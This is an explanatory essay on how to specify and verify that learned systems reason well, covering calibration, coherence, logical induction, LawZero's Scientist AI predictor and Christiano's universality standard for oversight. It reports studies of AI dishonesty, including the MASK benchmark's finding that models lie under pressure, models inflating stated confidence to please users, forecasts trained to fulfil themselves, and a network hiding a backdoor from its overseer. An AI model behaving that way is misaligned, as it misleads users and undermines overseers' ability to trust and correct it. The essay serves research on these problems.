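# Specifying and verifying that a learned system reasons well

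## What epistemic failure, specification and verification mean

Epistemic failure is a fault in how a system forms, holds or reports its beliefs. People and institutions are prone to it, and so are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than line-by-line programming. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are the best-known example today. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system's reasoning faces two problems. Specification is stating precisely what property the system must have, and verification is establishing, by proof or with a stated probability of error, that the system has that property. Computer scientists have done both for some ordinary software, but it is unclear how far either is possible for the reasoning of a neural network.

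A model that reads a patient's file and estimates the probability that the patient has a certain disease can illustrate these terms. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a similar system, comparing a language model's estimates of the risk of a serious complication after a brain haemorrhage with those of intensive-care specialists. The model gave falsely low risk estimates to fewer of the patients who later developed the complication, but it did so by rating risks higher overall. It was no better than the specialists at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't.

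### Error and failure

Suppose the model's credence that the patient has the disease (the probability it assigns to that statement) is 90%, and the patient turns out not to have it. That is an error, but it may not be a failure. If nine in ten patients with such a file have the disease, 90% was the right credence. Conversely, a model that based its 90% credence on the number of pages in the file would have failed even if the patient were ill.

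A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a credence's quality, so statisticians look at many outcomes. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. In the medical example in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), if a model puts the risk of a condition at 10% for a group of patients, one in ten of them should have the condition or go on to develop it. A calibrated model should be wrong about one in ten of the patients to whom it gives a 90% risk.

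A model can be calibrated without reasoning well. If 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a model that outputs 30% for everybody is calibrated, even though it uses no information about individual patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a stricter standard, "strong" calibration, which requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. That standard would exclude this model, but they call it utopian.

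### Five kinds of failure

The most familiar fault is unwarranted confidence, as when the evidence supports 60% and the model outputs 90%. Accurate models can have this fault too. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions to each of six models from 2024 and 2025 and had each model rate its certainty. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90.4%, but came fifth in calibration, with an average gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the smallest gap, 6 points. Such gaps matter when people act on the numbers. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of heart-disease risk that rank patients about equally well. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selects 110 men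 in every 1,000, while the one that overestimates risk selects 206. A threshold can also trigger abstention, where the model declines to answer or answers "unknown". Boie and colleagues point out that abstention withholds correct answers along with wrong ones.

A model's credences can also be incoherent, meaning that together they violate the laws of probability. The simplest example is giving 90% to "the patient has the disease" and 25% to "the patient does not". Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that the laboratory mixed up the blood sample, a 30% chance of disease if it did, and an 80% chance of disease if it did not. Those figures imply that the probability of disease is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70, so the model contradicts itself if it answers 90% when asked directly.

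In *Latent Coherence* (2026), Potash ran this kind of test on seven frontier models, asking for each probability in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a coherence check can help identify likely errors without an answer key. Checking the probabilities of a statement and its negation takes even less work. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a specialised decision model called Jev missed the required total of 1 by 0.064, and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B missed it by 0.122 or 0.293, depending on how the researchers extracted its probabilities.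 A coherent model can still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every healthy person in the country a 90% probability of disease and a 10% probability of no disease.

An invalid inference is a step that does not follow from its premises. In a classic medical example, someone learns that a test detects 90% of cases and concludes that a patient with a positive result has a 90% chance of being ill. If 100 of 10,000 people have the disease and the test also gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy, it flags 90 of the ill and 990 of the healthy. A person with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being ill, or about 8%. That 8% is a Bayesian posterior, the credence that results from updating a starting distribution (here, 1 in 100) on all the data by the rules of probability. An invalid step differs from a bad premise, such as a symptom that is not in the patient's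 file. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which classifies the wrong answers that models give to unanswerable questions about images, scores the two faults separately.

Neglect of available evidence can make a model's conclusion poor even when every step of its reasoning is valid. For example, a scan on page 40 of the file nearly rules out the disease, but the model's credence stays at 90%. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and o3, as search agents on an artificial internet with a misleading page at the top of the results. Their accuracy fell sharply while their stated confidence stayed high. Searching extensively often didn't help, because the models still failed to put together what they had found.

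The remaining fault is in what the model reports. Its own credence is 60%, but it outputs 90% because the user is plainly hoping for a firm diagnosis. Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true, while truthfulness means saying what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty by asking models factual questions neutrally, then again in situations that rewarded a false answer. It treated the answer a model gave without pressure as the model's belief, provided that its answers to related questions agreed. None of the leading models of early 2025 was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In a milder version of the fault, which *TRAPSBench* also tracks, a model expresses doubt in its written reasoning but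 leaves it out of its final answer.

### What one can prove about a sorting program

Sorting a list of numbers is easy to specify. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, does it in one line: for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. The textbook's proofs are written for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof in a formal language. Lean is another proof assistant.

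Trying to prove a program correct can reveal errors that years of use have missed. TimSort, which Tim Peters developed in 2002, became the default sorting routine of Python, Java and Android, and runs on billions of devices. It divides a list into stretches that are already in order, records their lengths, and merges them. To save memory, it reserves little room for that record and relies on a rule about the lengths to keep the number of stretches small. In 2013 a team including de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research institute CWI, tried to prove the Java version correct and could not, because the program enforced the rule only on the three latest stretches, which does not guarantee that the rest follow it. The team constructed a list that made TimSort crash. Checking four stretches instead of three fixed the error. The proof for the repaired version took more than two million inference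 steps.

Even so, a proof covers only what its specification states. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) reports a proof that the new version is free of this bug, but always producing sorted output is a separate property. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich later proved the Java library's other sorting routine correct.

The verifier is whatever decides whether to approve a system or an answer. It is sound if it never approves one that breaks the specification. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, so computer scientists also ask for completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete verifier as one that recognises every true property as true.

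A user can also trust a sorted list without trusting the program that sorted it. Along with the list, the program can return the place each number had in the input. A short checker then confirms that every place occurs exactly once, that the numbers match, and that neighbours are in order. The extra record is a certificate, which lets someone else check a claim without trusting whoever made it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that attach such a record to each output. One of its checkers fits on a page, which makes it practical to prove the checker correct even when the main program is too complicated to prove correct.

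### Why "reasons well about diagnoses" is harder to state

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that correctness often has a natural definition for programs but is unclear for neural networks. Nobody can specify exactly when a picture shows a dog, and if someone could, they probably wouldn't need a network to recognize one. It is possible to specify narrower properties, such as that a small change to the image does not change its label.

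The medical model has the same difficulty, but worse. "Output 100% if the patient is ill and 0% otherwise" is precise, but no reasoner could satisfy it from a file, and it counts all honest uncertainty as error. A model can be calibrated without reading the file, and coherent even if its credences have no connection to the patient. Requiring the Bayesian posterior would exclude both cases, but someone must then choose the prior and define what counts as all the data. Banning invalid inference requires a formal version of notes that doctors wrote in ordinary language, and machine translation into that version, called autoformalisation, can introduce errors. Requiring honesty means defining what the model believes.

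*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It adds that many specifications also need a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. A specification for sorting doesn't need one, because it concerns only the list. A diagnosis is a claim about a patient's body, so a proof about the diagnosis is only as good as the model of that body.

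The purpose of the reasoning is itself unsettled. Boge argues in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* that truth, knowledge and understanding can each be the final aim of an inquiry, depending on the context. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without explaining how they fold. Similarly, a hospital might be content with a diagnostic model that is accurate but explains nothing, while a researcher studying the disease might want the explanation too.

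Being able to read a network's weights, the numbers set by training, does not remove the need for a specification, because it may still be unclear what the network computes. Bollig gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three intermediate units and one output, thirteen numbers in all. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a few lines of algebra prove that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is much less clear what it does. It turns 3 and 2 into 3.049, 4 and 9 into 9.026, and 4 and 93 into 92.79, which suggests that it approximates the larger input. But for −5 and −3 it gives 0.07, which is far from −3. Weights can be hard to interpret even in a network this small, and large language models have billions of them. A system is opaque when its weights are readable but nobody understands their role in the reasoning.

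### What a guarantee attaches to

A claim that an AI is guaranteed to reason well can be about a training process or about one trained network with fixed weights. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study whether any training strategy (a choice of objective, data and learning algorithm, among other things) reliably produces an honest system. A positive result would cover networks that nobody has trained yet. A claim about one trained network might be that it is calibrated on a given hospital's patients. That claim no longer applies once the developer retrains the network.

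*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who gets an answer from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The student cannot tell from the score whether this answer is right. The paper proposes that the model also has to convince a verifier, which asks it a series of questions. For any input, and however powerful the model is, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, a small number fixed in advance. The student can then rely on an accepted answer without knowing anything about the network.

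Guarantees also differ in scope. Some hold for every input, as the specification of sorting does. Others hold for most inputs from a stated distribution, such as 95% of patients drawn at random from those a clinic sees. Amit and colleagues combine the two. Their verifier's soundness holds for every input, while the model's ability to convince it is averaged over a distribution. If the verifier accepts with probability β on inputs from that distribution, the model is correct on at least a fraction β − *s* of them.

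A guarantee about a distribution is reliable only to the extent that the cases a system encounters match that distribution. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model overestimated the risk and gave probabilities that were too extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. A million safe miles suggest a low failure rate, but only while other drivers keep behaving the same way around the cars.

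Researchers disagree about what to specify or check. Some define good reasoning as closeness to ideal beliefs, and others as whatever an informed judge would trust. Some would check the conclusions and leave the reasoner unspecified, while others want a proof about the network itself. A further view, which conflicts with all of these, is that nobody can specify competence in open-ended reasoning in advance. The disputes are about whether a system can pass a test of good judgement without knowledge, whether behaviour reveals belief, and whether a guarantee can cover every possible input. They are also about how many questions a reliable reasoner must leave unanswered, what samples of behaviour can establish, and whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

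## The view that good reasoning is closeness to ideal beliefs

This view assumes that for any body of evidence there is a set of credences that a perfect reasoner would have, and it measures epistemic failure by distance from those credences. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a patient being ill when the ideal is 60%, it has failed by 30 percentage points, whether or not the patient turns out to be ill. The main difficulty is defining the ideal. There are strong arguments that it must be coherent, but there is far less agreement about what else it requires, and no computer can fully reach it.

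### Coherence and accuracy

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. If credences are fair prices for bets, this person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, they spend $1.20 and collect exactly $1, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. If the credences summed to 0.8 rather than 1.2, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from them instead. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used guaranteed losses of this kind, called Dutch books, to argue that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

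One might object that losing money is a practical misfortune, not a fault in one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys arguments that don't rely on bets. In any state of the world, the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. The Brier score measures distance from that ideal by squaring the gap for each statement and adding the results. If someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, one gap is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. These penalties are the same whether or not it rains, so the coherent pair is closer to the ideal in either case.

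In general, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible state of the world, and no coherent set has such a rival. This theorem covers any continuous measure of accuracy that is strictly proper, meaning that someone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. If we score only the statement that it will rain, someone whose credence in it is 0.7 expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for reporting 0.7, and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Without the squaring, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so training a model on that score would push it towards overconfidence.

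Accuracy may not be all that matters, though. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a trick coin about which the only evidence is that its chance of heads is 0.7. Someone gives 0.7 to heads and, incoherently, 0.6 to tails. The credences 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate however the coin lands, but these and all other pairs with that advantage depart from the 0.7 that the evidence supports for heads. Keeping 0.7 for heads and lowering tails to 0.3 restores coherence but is not always more accurate. If the coin lands tails, the penalty is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the incoherent pair. The theorem shows that the original pair is faulty, but choosing the correction requires evidence.

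The choice of measure can also be disputed. Graham Oddie points out that some falsehoods are nearer to the truth than others. The flag of Suriname has one star. Someone who is certain that it has two seems closer to the truth than someone who is evenly split between two and three, yet receives a larger Brier penalty (2 against 1.5). Similarly, a medical model that is certain of a disease closely related to the real one would receive a larger penalty than a model evenly split between that disease and a more distantly related one.

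Another problem arises if reasoners can choose which questions to have opinions about. A credence of 0.5 in rain alone has a penalty of 0.25, half the penalty for a credence of 0.5 in each of rain and no rain, so a reasoner can lower its penalty by having fewer opinions. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't help, because the best strategy is then to be certain of one trivial truth and have no other opinions. Anyone who wants to use distance as a specification therefore has to fix the list of questions first.

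Coherence only constrains how credences fit together at one time. Similar arguments support planning to update by the rules of probability when new evidence arrives, which leads to the Bayesian posterior. But the posterior depends on the prior, the distribution the reasoner starts with. If 1 in 1,000 people were ill instead of 1 in 100, the earlier positive test result would mean a 0.9% chance of disease instead of 8%. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always determines a single rational set of credences. If it doesn't, distance from the ideal has no definite value until someone chooses a prior.

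### Why no computer can be fully coherent

Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic. The laws of probability forbid giving a statement less credence than something that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for every digit of π, though the reasoner can still be unsure about empirical facts such as the weather. The betting argument is just as demanding, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who prices φ at 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that avoiding every such bet requires logical omniscience, meaning certainty about every logical truth.

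No computer program can have ideal beliefs about arithmetic, meaning credence 1 in every truth and credence 0 in every falsehood. Such a program could determine whether any given program ever stops running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) keeps the betting test but limits who may bet. On each of an endless series of days, the reasoner assigns prices between $0 and $1 to statements in a formal language, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established statements. A trader is a program that takes the day's prices and returns orders to buy and sell shares. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without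 limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. A logical inductor also has many other properties of good reasoning, because some trader could profit from a reasoner that lacked them. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. If no quick method predicts late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for later and later digits. A reasoner that kept pricing these statements at 30 cents would lose to a trader who sold every share, since only about one in ten pays out. The prices also become fully coherent in the limit.

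The choice of time limit for the traders matters little. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a short technical post, sketches a proof that the same reasoner also withstands traders with exponentially more time, if we consider only its prices on certain widely spaced days (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on).

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its good properties emerge only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The criterion is also hard to use as a test because it concerns only long-run behavior. They prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so no finite record of a system's answers could show that the system breaks the criterion. Their guarantee covers an algorithm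 that people wrote and can reason about, and nobody has that kind of access to the reasoning of an opaque network.

### Training a network towards the posterior

Logical induction deals with formal statements, but a diagnosis is a claim about the world in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses ordinary-language claims. The paper comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI around a predictor that only estimates probabilities. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, describes the plan as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

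The predictor takes a context *x* and a statement *y*, and outputs a probability Q(*y* | *x*). Its target is the posterior Pₙ(*y* | *x*), obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on a dataset of *n* records. The prior is meant to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its outputs depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of its answers. This differs slightly from honesty in the sense of saying what one believes, and they acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, that is, getting a network to report everything it has learned.

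Ordinary text makes poor training data for this purpose because people write false things for their own ends. A preparatory step called contextualisation therefore records every source as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act states that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Most sources become communication acts. In a patient's file, the laboratory's potassium reading would be a factual observation, and the patient's statement that the pain began on Tuesday would be a communication act.

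Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. It is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim itself is false. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people making the claims without adopting their view.

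If most records only show what people said, the predictor needs some way to learn what is true. The paper uses latent statements for this, meaning statements whose truth the data never show directly. When a record shows someone asserting *x*, the possible explanations must include the latent statement "*x* is true". A component called the explainer proposes such statements, and the predictor assigns their probabilities. The predictor can then average over several sets of proposals to improve its answer.

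Suppose a compound has a 0.5 probability of being toxic. If it is toxic, a laboratory will publish the claim that it is with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the laboratory will publish the same claim with probability 0.2. After two independent laboratories have published the claim, the posterior is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95. If the second laboratory copied the first, its claim adds no evidence and the posterior is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. The dates and sources in the records help the predictor distinguish these cases. Imitating text does not similarly require a model to discount a claim that people repeat.

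Training minimises an objective J, which must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. This resembles strict propriety but is harder to achieve, because a Brier score compares a prediction with an outcome, and for many latent statements, such as what somebody intended, no outcome is ever observed. The paper requires this property of J but does not give a formula that satisfies it.

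### Epistemic caution

The trained predictor can also serve as a classifier with three outputs. It returns True if the probability is close enough to 1, False if it is close enough to 0, and Unknown otherwise. The worst fault in such a classifier is confidence that the evidence does not support, and Bengio and colleagues define this fault exactly. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question (*x*, *y*) if either

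- Q(*y* | *x*) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(*y* | *x*) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(*y* | *x*) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(*y* | *x*) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, a failure is a prediction above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or a prediction below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10. Some cases:

| Prediction | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | 0.82 | Yes | Confident, and the posterior is below 0.90 |
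| 0.96 | 0.92 | No | The posterior is not below 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.50 | No | The prediction is not above 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes | Confident, and the posterior is above 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No | Excessive doubt does not count |

The case at the top is a predictor that does not account for the copying in the toxicity example. The definition does not depend on whether the statement is true, which is consistent with the distinction between error and failure.

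A predictor is ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of failures among the questions it will face in use tends to zero as training continues. It is epistemically cautious if this holds for every ρ between 0 and 1. Under this stricter definition, the prediction of 0.94 in the table counts as a failure because it fails at ρ = 0.2, where the limits are 0.90 and 0.80. A version for a single network after finite training allows failures on at most a fraction ε of questions. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the network may be overconfident in this sense on at most one question in a hundred.

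Caution is a one-sided standard that a predictor can meet perfectly by always outputting 50%, so the paper makes it only one part of accuracy. An accurate predictor must also approach the posterior and interpret questions as people intend them.

### What the accuracy argument proves

Bengio and colleagues label the steps in their argument. Those labelled theorems or propositions follow deductively from the stated definitions, requirements and assumptions, while those labelled claims or assumptions rest partly on informal reasoning. These labels show how much of the argument depends on training going well.

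Assumption 4.11 states that with enough data and computation the predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning that it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a question unless the data warrant it. If "the patient is stable" could mean two things in a note, the ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. The paper supports the assumption by pointing to the linguistic skill of existing models. It adds that the same words are used both to state a fact and to give the content of people's claims about it, so their meaning has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many authors at once. An unintended meaning would fit some of this evidence but should have trouble fitting all of it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how a network will generalise. The paper proposes testing this prediction with pairs of questions that differ only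 in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's statement of it.

The argument depends more on Assumption 4.13, which is that as training continues, the gap between prediction and posterior shrinks to zero on all but a vanishing share of the questions that users ask. Proposition 4.14, that the predictor is ρ-epistemically cautious, follows in a few lines. Every failure at level ρ involves a gap of more than ρ/2, which is 0.05 when ρ = 0.1, so if gaps of that size become rare, failures do too. The proof is sound, but someone who doubts that the network will be cautious has the same reason to doubt the assumption.

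Proposition 4.16 covers observable statements whose truth one can deduce from the data. With enough data and computation, the predictor's True, False and Unknown answers to these statements approach those of a posterior based on unlimited data. The proof requires the data to keep revealing more about the world's causal structure. It also concludes that the predictor approaches the posterior as computation grows, because the posterior is the only minimum of J. But a unique minimum only shows where a perfect optimiser would end up, and neural network training can stall elsewhere, so the proposition also needs something like Assumption 4.13.

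Most interesting statements cannot be deduced from data. Claim 4.18 handles these through statements about the posterior itself. It may be impossible to establish whether the sender of an email meant to deceive, but "the posterior probability that the sender meant to deceive is between 0.10 and 0.30" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. If predictions lie within 0.03 of the posterior, a prediction between 0.13 and 0.27 establishes it. The paper leaves measuring the size of this error to future work, so nobody yet knows how wide the margin should be.

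Under Assumptions 4.11 and 4.13, the predictor is accurate given enough data and computation (Claim 4.19). This guarantee applies only in the limit of training, so it does not certify any existing network. It also does not cover single answers, since a partly trained predictor may be badly overconfident on rare questions. Existing language models are excluded because the design starts from random weights, not from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

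### Predictions that change what they predict

The accuracy argument for coherence assumes that your credence in a proposition does not affect whether the proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that breaks this assumption. A mind-reader makes *X* false if your credence in *X* is above 0.5 and true if it is at most 0.5. The one exception is that the mind-reader makes *X* true if your credences are 0.8 in *X* and 0.1 in its negation. This pair of credences is incoherent, but holding it is the only way to be accurate in this case.

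Real forecasts can have milder effects of the same kind. Suppose a central bank publishes a probability *q* of a bank run, and publishing it changes the actual probability to 0.1 + 0.6*q*. A forecast of 0.10 would be wrong as soon as it appeared, because the true figure would be 0.16. The only forecast that remains correct is 0.25. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to estimate what would happen if the system released a given number. Separate code then looks for a number that would remain correct once released. There may be several such numbers, or none, as in the mind-reader's case. If there are none, the code uses the nearest approximation. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypotheticals accurately as an open problem.

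If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, a network might learn to make them come true. The design therefore requires what the paper calls consequence invariance, meaning that no training signal depends on the consequences of releasing an answer. The paper's main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause some specified harm even with a safety filter in place. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with about the same value of J, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

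The theorem is easy to prove, but its value depends on whether R and C are small. In the paper's example of why R might be small, a chatbot can do serious harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each wrong approval had a chance of 1 in 100 and they were all independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a network's errors are rarely independent, and a single mistaken generalisation about which messages are safe could produce all of them at once. The paper gives the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. According to the paper, neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but could not confirm it on their own.

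### When the ideal itself is wrong

A predictor can match the posterior exactly and still be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a class of models that leaves out the truth. If the dataset contains no cases of a rare side effect, the posterior may give it almost no weight, and a perfect predictor will do the same. The safety theorem has the same limitation, since its measure of harm is based on the posterior and not on what would actually happen. Bengio and colleagues write that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

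More data should help, because the true theory generated the data, so its posterior probability tends to rise as data accumulate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, uses this to derive bounds on the risk of harm. If the data points are independent draws from the same distribution, the true theory comes to dominate its rivals. The bounds hold only with some probability, and tightening them lowers that probability.

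Contextualisation is another weak point, because the paper gives requirements for it but no finished algorithm. An error at this stage is serious, since the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. Deciding what counts as a fact can also require the kind of judgement that the predictor is supposed to supply. The paper's own example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers inferred from measurements with the help of a theory. Recording nearly everything as somebody's claim would avoid the problem but leave the predictor with fewer facts to learn from. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends data-quality checks and more frequent abstention. Its guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false. They do not ensure that the predictor will converge on moral truth, although a dataset can record that someone called torture wrong.

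Most of the published criticism concerns earlier versions of the proposal. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines whether the conditions of the guarantee in Bengio's previous work on bounding harm can be enforced without assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish. The same question applies to the accuracy argument of 2026. Its Assumption 4.13 comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the paper gives outsiders no way to check the assumption for a given network, because computing the posterior and comparing it with the network's answers would take far too much computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

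The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that nobody can deduce the correct causal model of the world without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A passive observer who sees that two things go together cannot always tell which one causes the other. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people are mostly right when they describe causes. The response to the commenter was that a system relying on these assumptions would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

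The 2026 paper partly answers this objection. Its causal models follow the order of events in time, and its data can include the results of experiments people have run. Where two models fit all the records equally well, the predictor should average over them. This is right for a system judged against the posterior, but the predictor can then be free of epistemic failure, as this view defines it, and still not identify what causes a disease.

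*AI Safety* (2026), published two months after LawZero's paper, proposes combining the predictor's risk estimates with independent verification and other controls that are unlikely to fail in the same way. This would reduce the harm from a predictor that had not converged. It would also give some protection if the posterior itself were wrong, provided that the other controls did not rely on the same data.

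## The view that good reasoning is what an informed judge would trust

A doctor who has read a patient's file and seen the scan is better informed than one who has only read the file. We can say this without knowing the ideal credence for that patient. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tries to base a standard on such comparisons. A system meets it if an informed judge would trust the system over any computation of comparable complexity. The standard doesn't require a definition of knowledge or justified belief, which Christiano says he has no idea how to give.

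The intended use is oversight. If a network designs a computer with a hidden backdoor, its overseer should know about the backdoor too.

### What a computation believes

Christiano calls the overseer A and the computation it has to match C. A answers questions, so its beliefs are whatever it answers. This won't work for C, which may output only chess moves, or may answer dishonestly. Christiano therefore considers several ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation:

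- Assume that C has a goal and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. A chess program's moves may imply that it expects Black to win a certain line of play.
- Ask how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then C knows that it is prime.
- Look at one part of C, or at C under particular conditions, such as a bilingual system answering in Spanish.

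These methods may disagree. Christiano requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C, rather than trying to pick the right method. If a diagnostic network's output depends on a shadow in the scan, A must know what the shadow indicates, even if the output never mentions it.

### Comparing two sets of beliefs

Christiano calls it "totally unachievable" to be more accurate on every question, which is the obvious definition of "better informed". Learning something true almost always moves some credences in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a medical test, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to 8%. If the patient is healthy, someone who knows the result is further from the truth than someone who doesn't.

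Christiano instead compares the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a judge. The first set dominates the second if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every X and every Φ, where

- X is a bounded quantity, such as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not;
- E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of beliefs, each a table with an expected value for every quantity, so that E₁[X] is the first forecaster's credence that the patient is ill;
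- E is the judge's own expectation;
- Φ is something the judge learns about the two tables, such as "the first forecast is about 30% and the second is about 80%".

Whatever the judge learns about the two forecasters, its best estimate of X equals its best estimate of the first forecaster's estimate of X.

Suppose 50 patients have suspicious files. One doctor sees the file and the scan, and another sees only the file.

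| Scan | Patients | Ill | First doctor's forecast | Second doctor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 3 | 30% | 80% |
| Abnormal | 40 | 37 | 92.5% | 80% |

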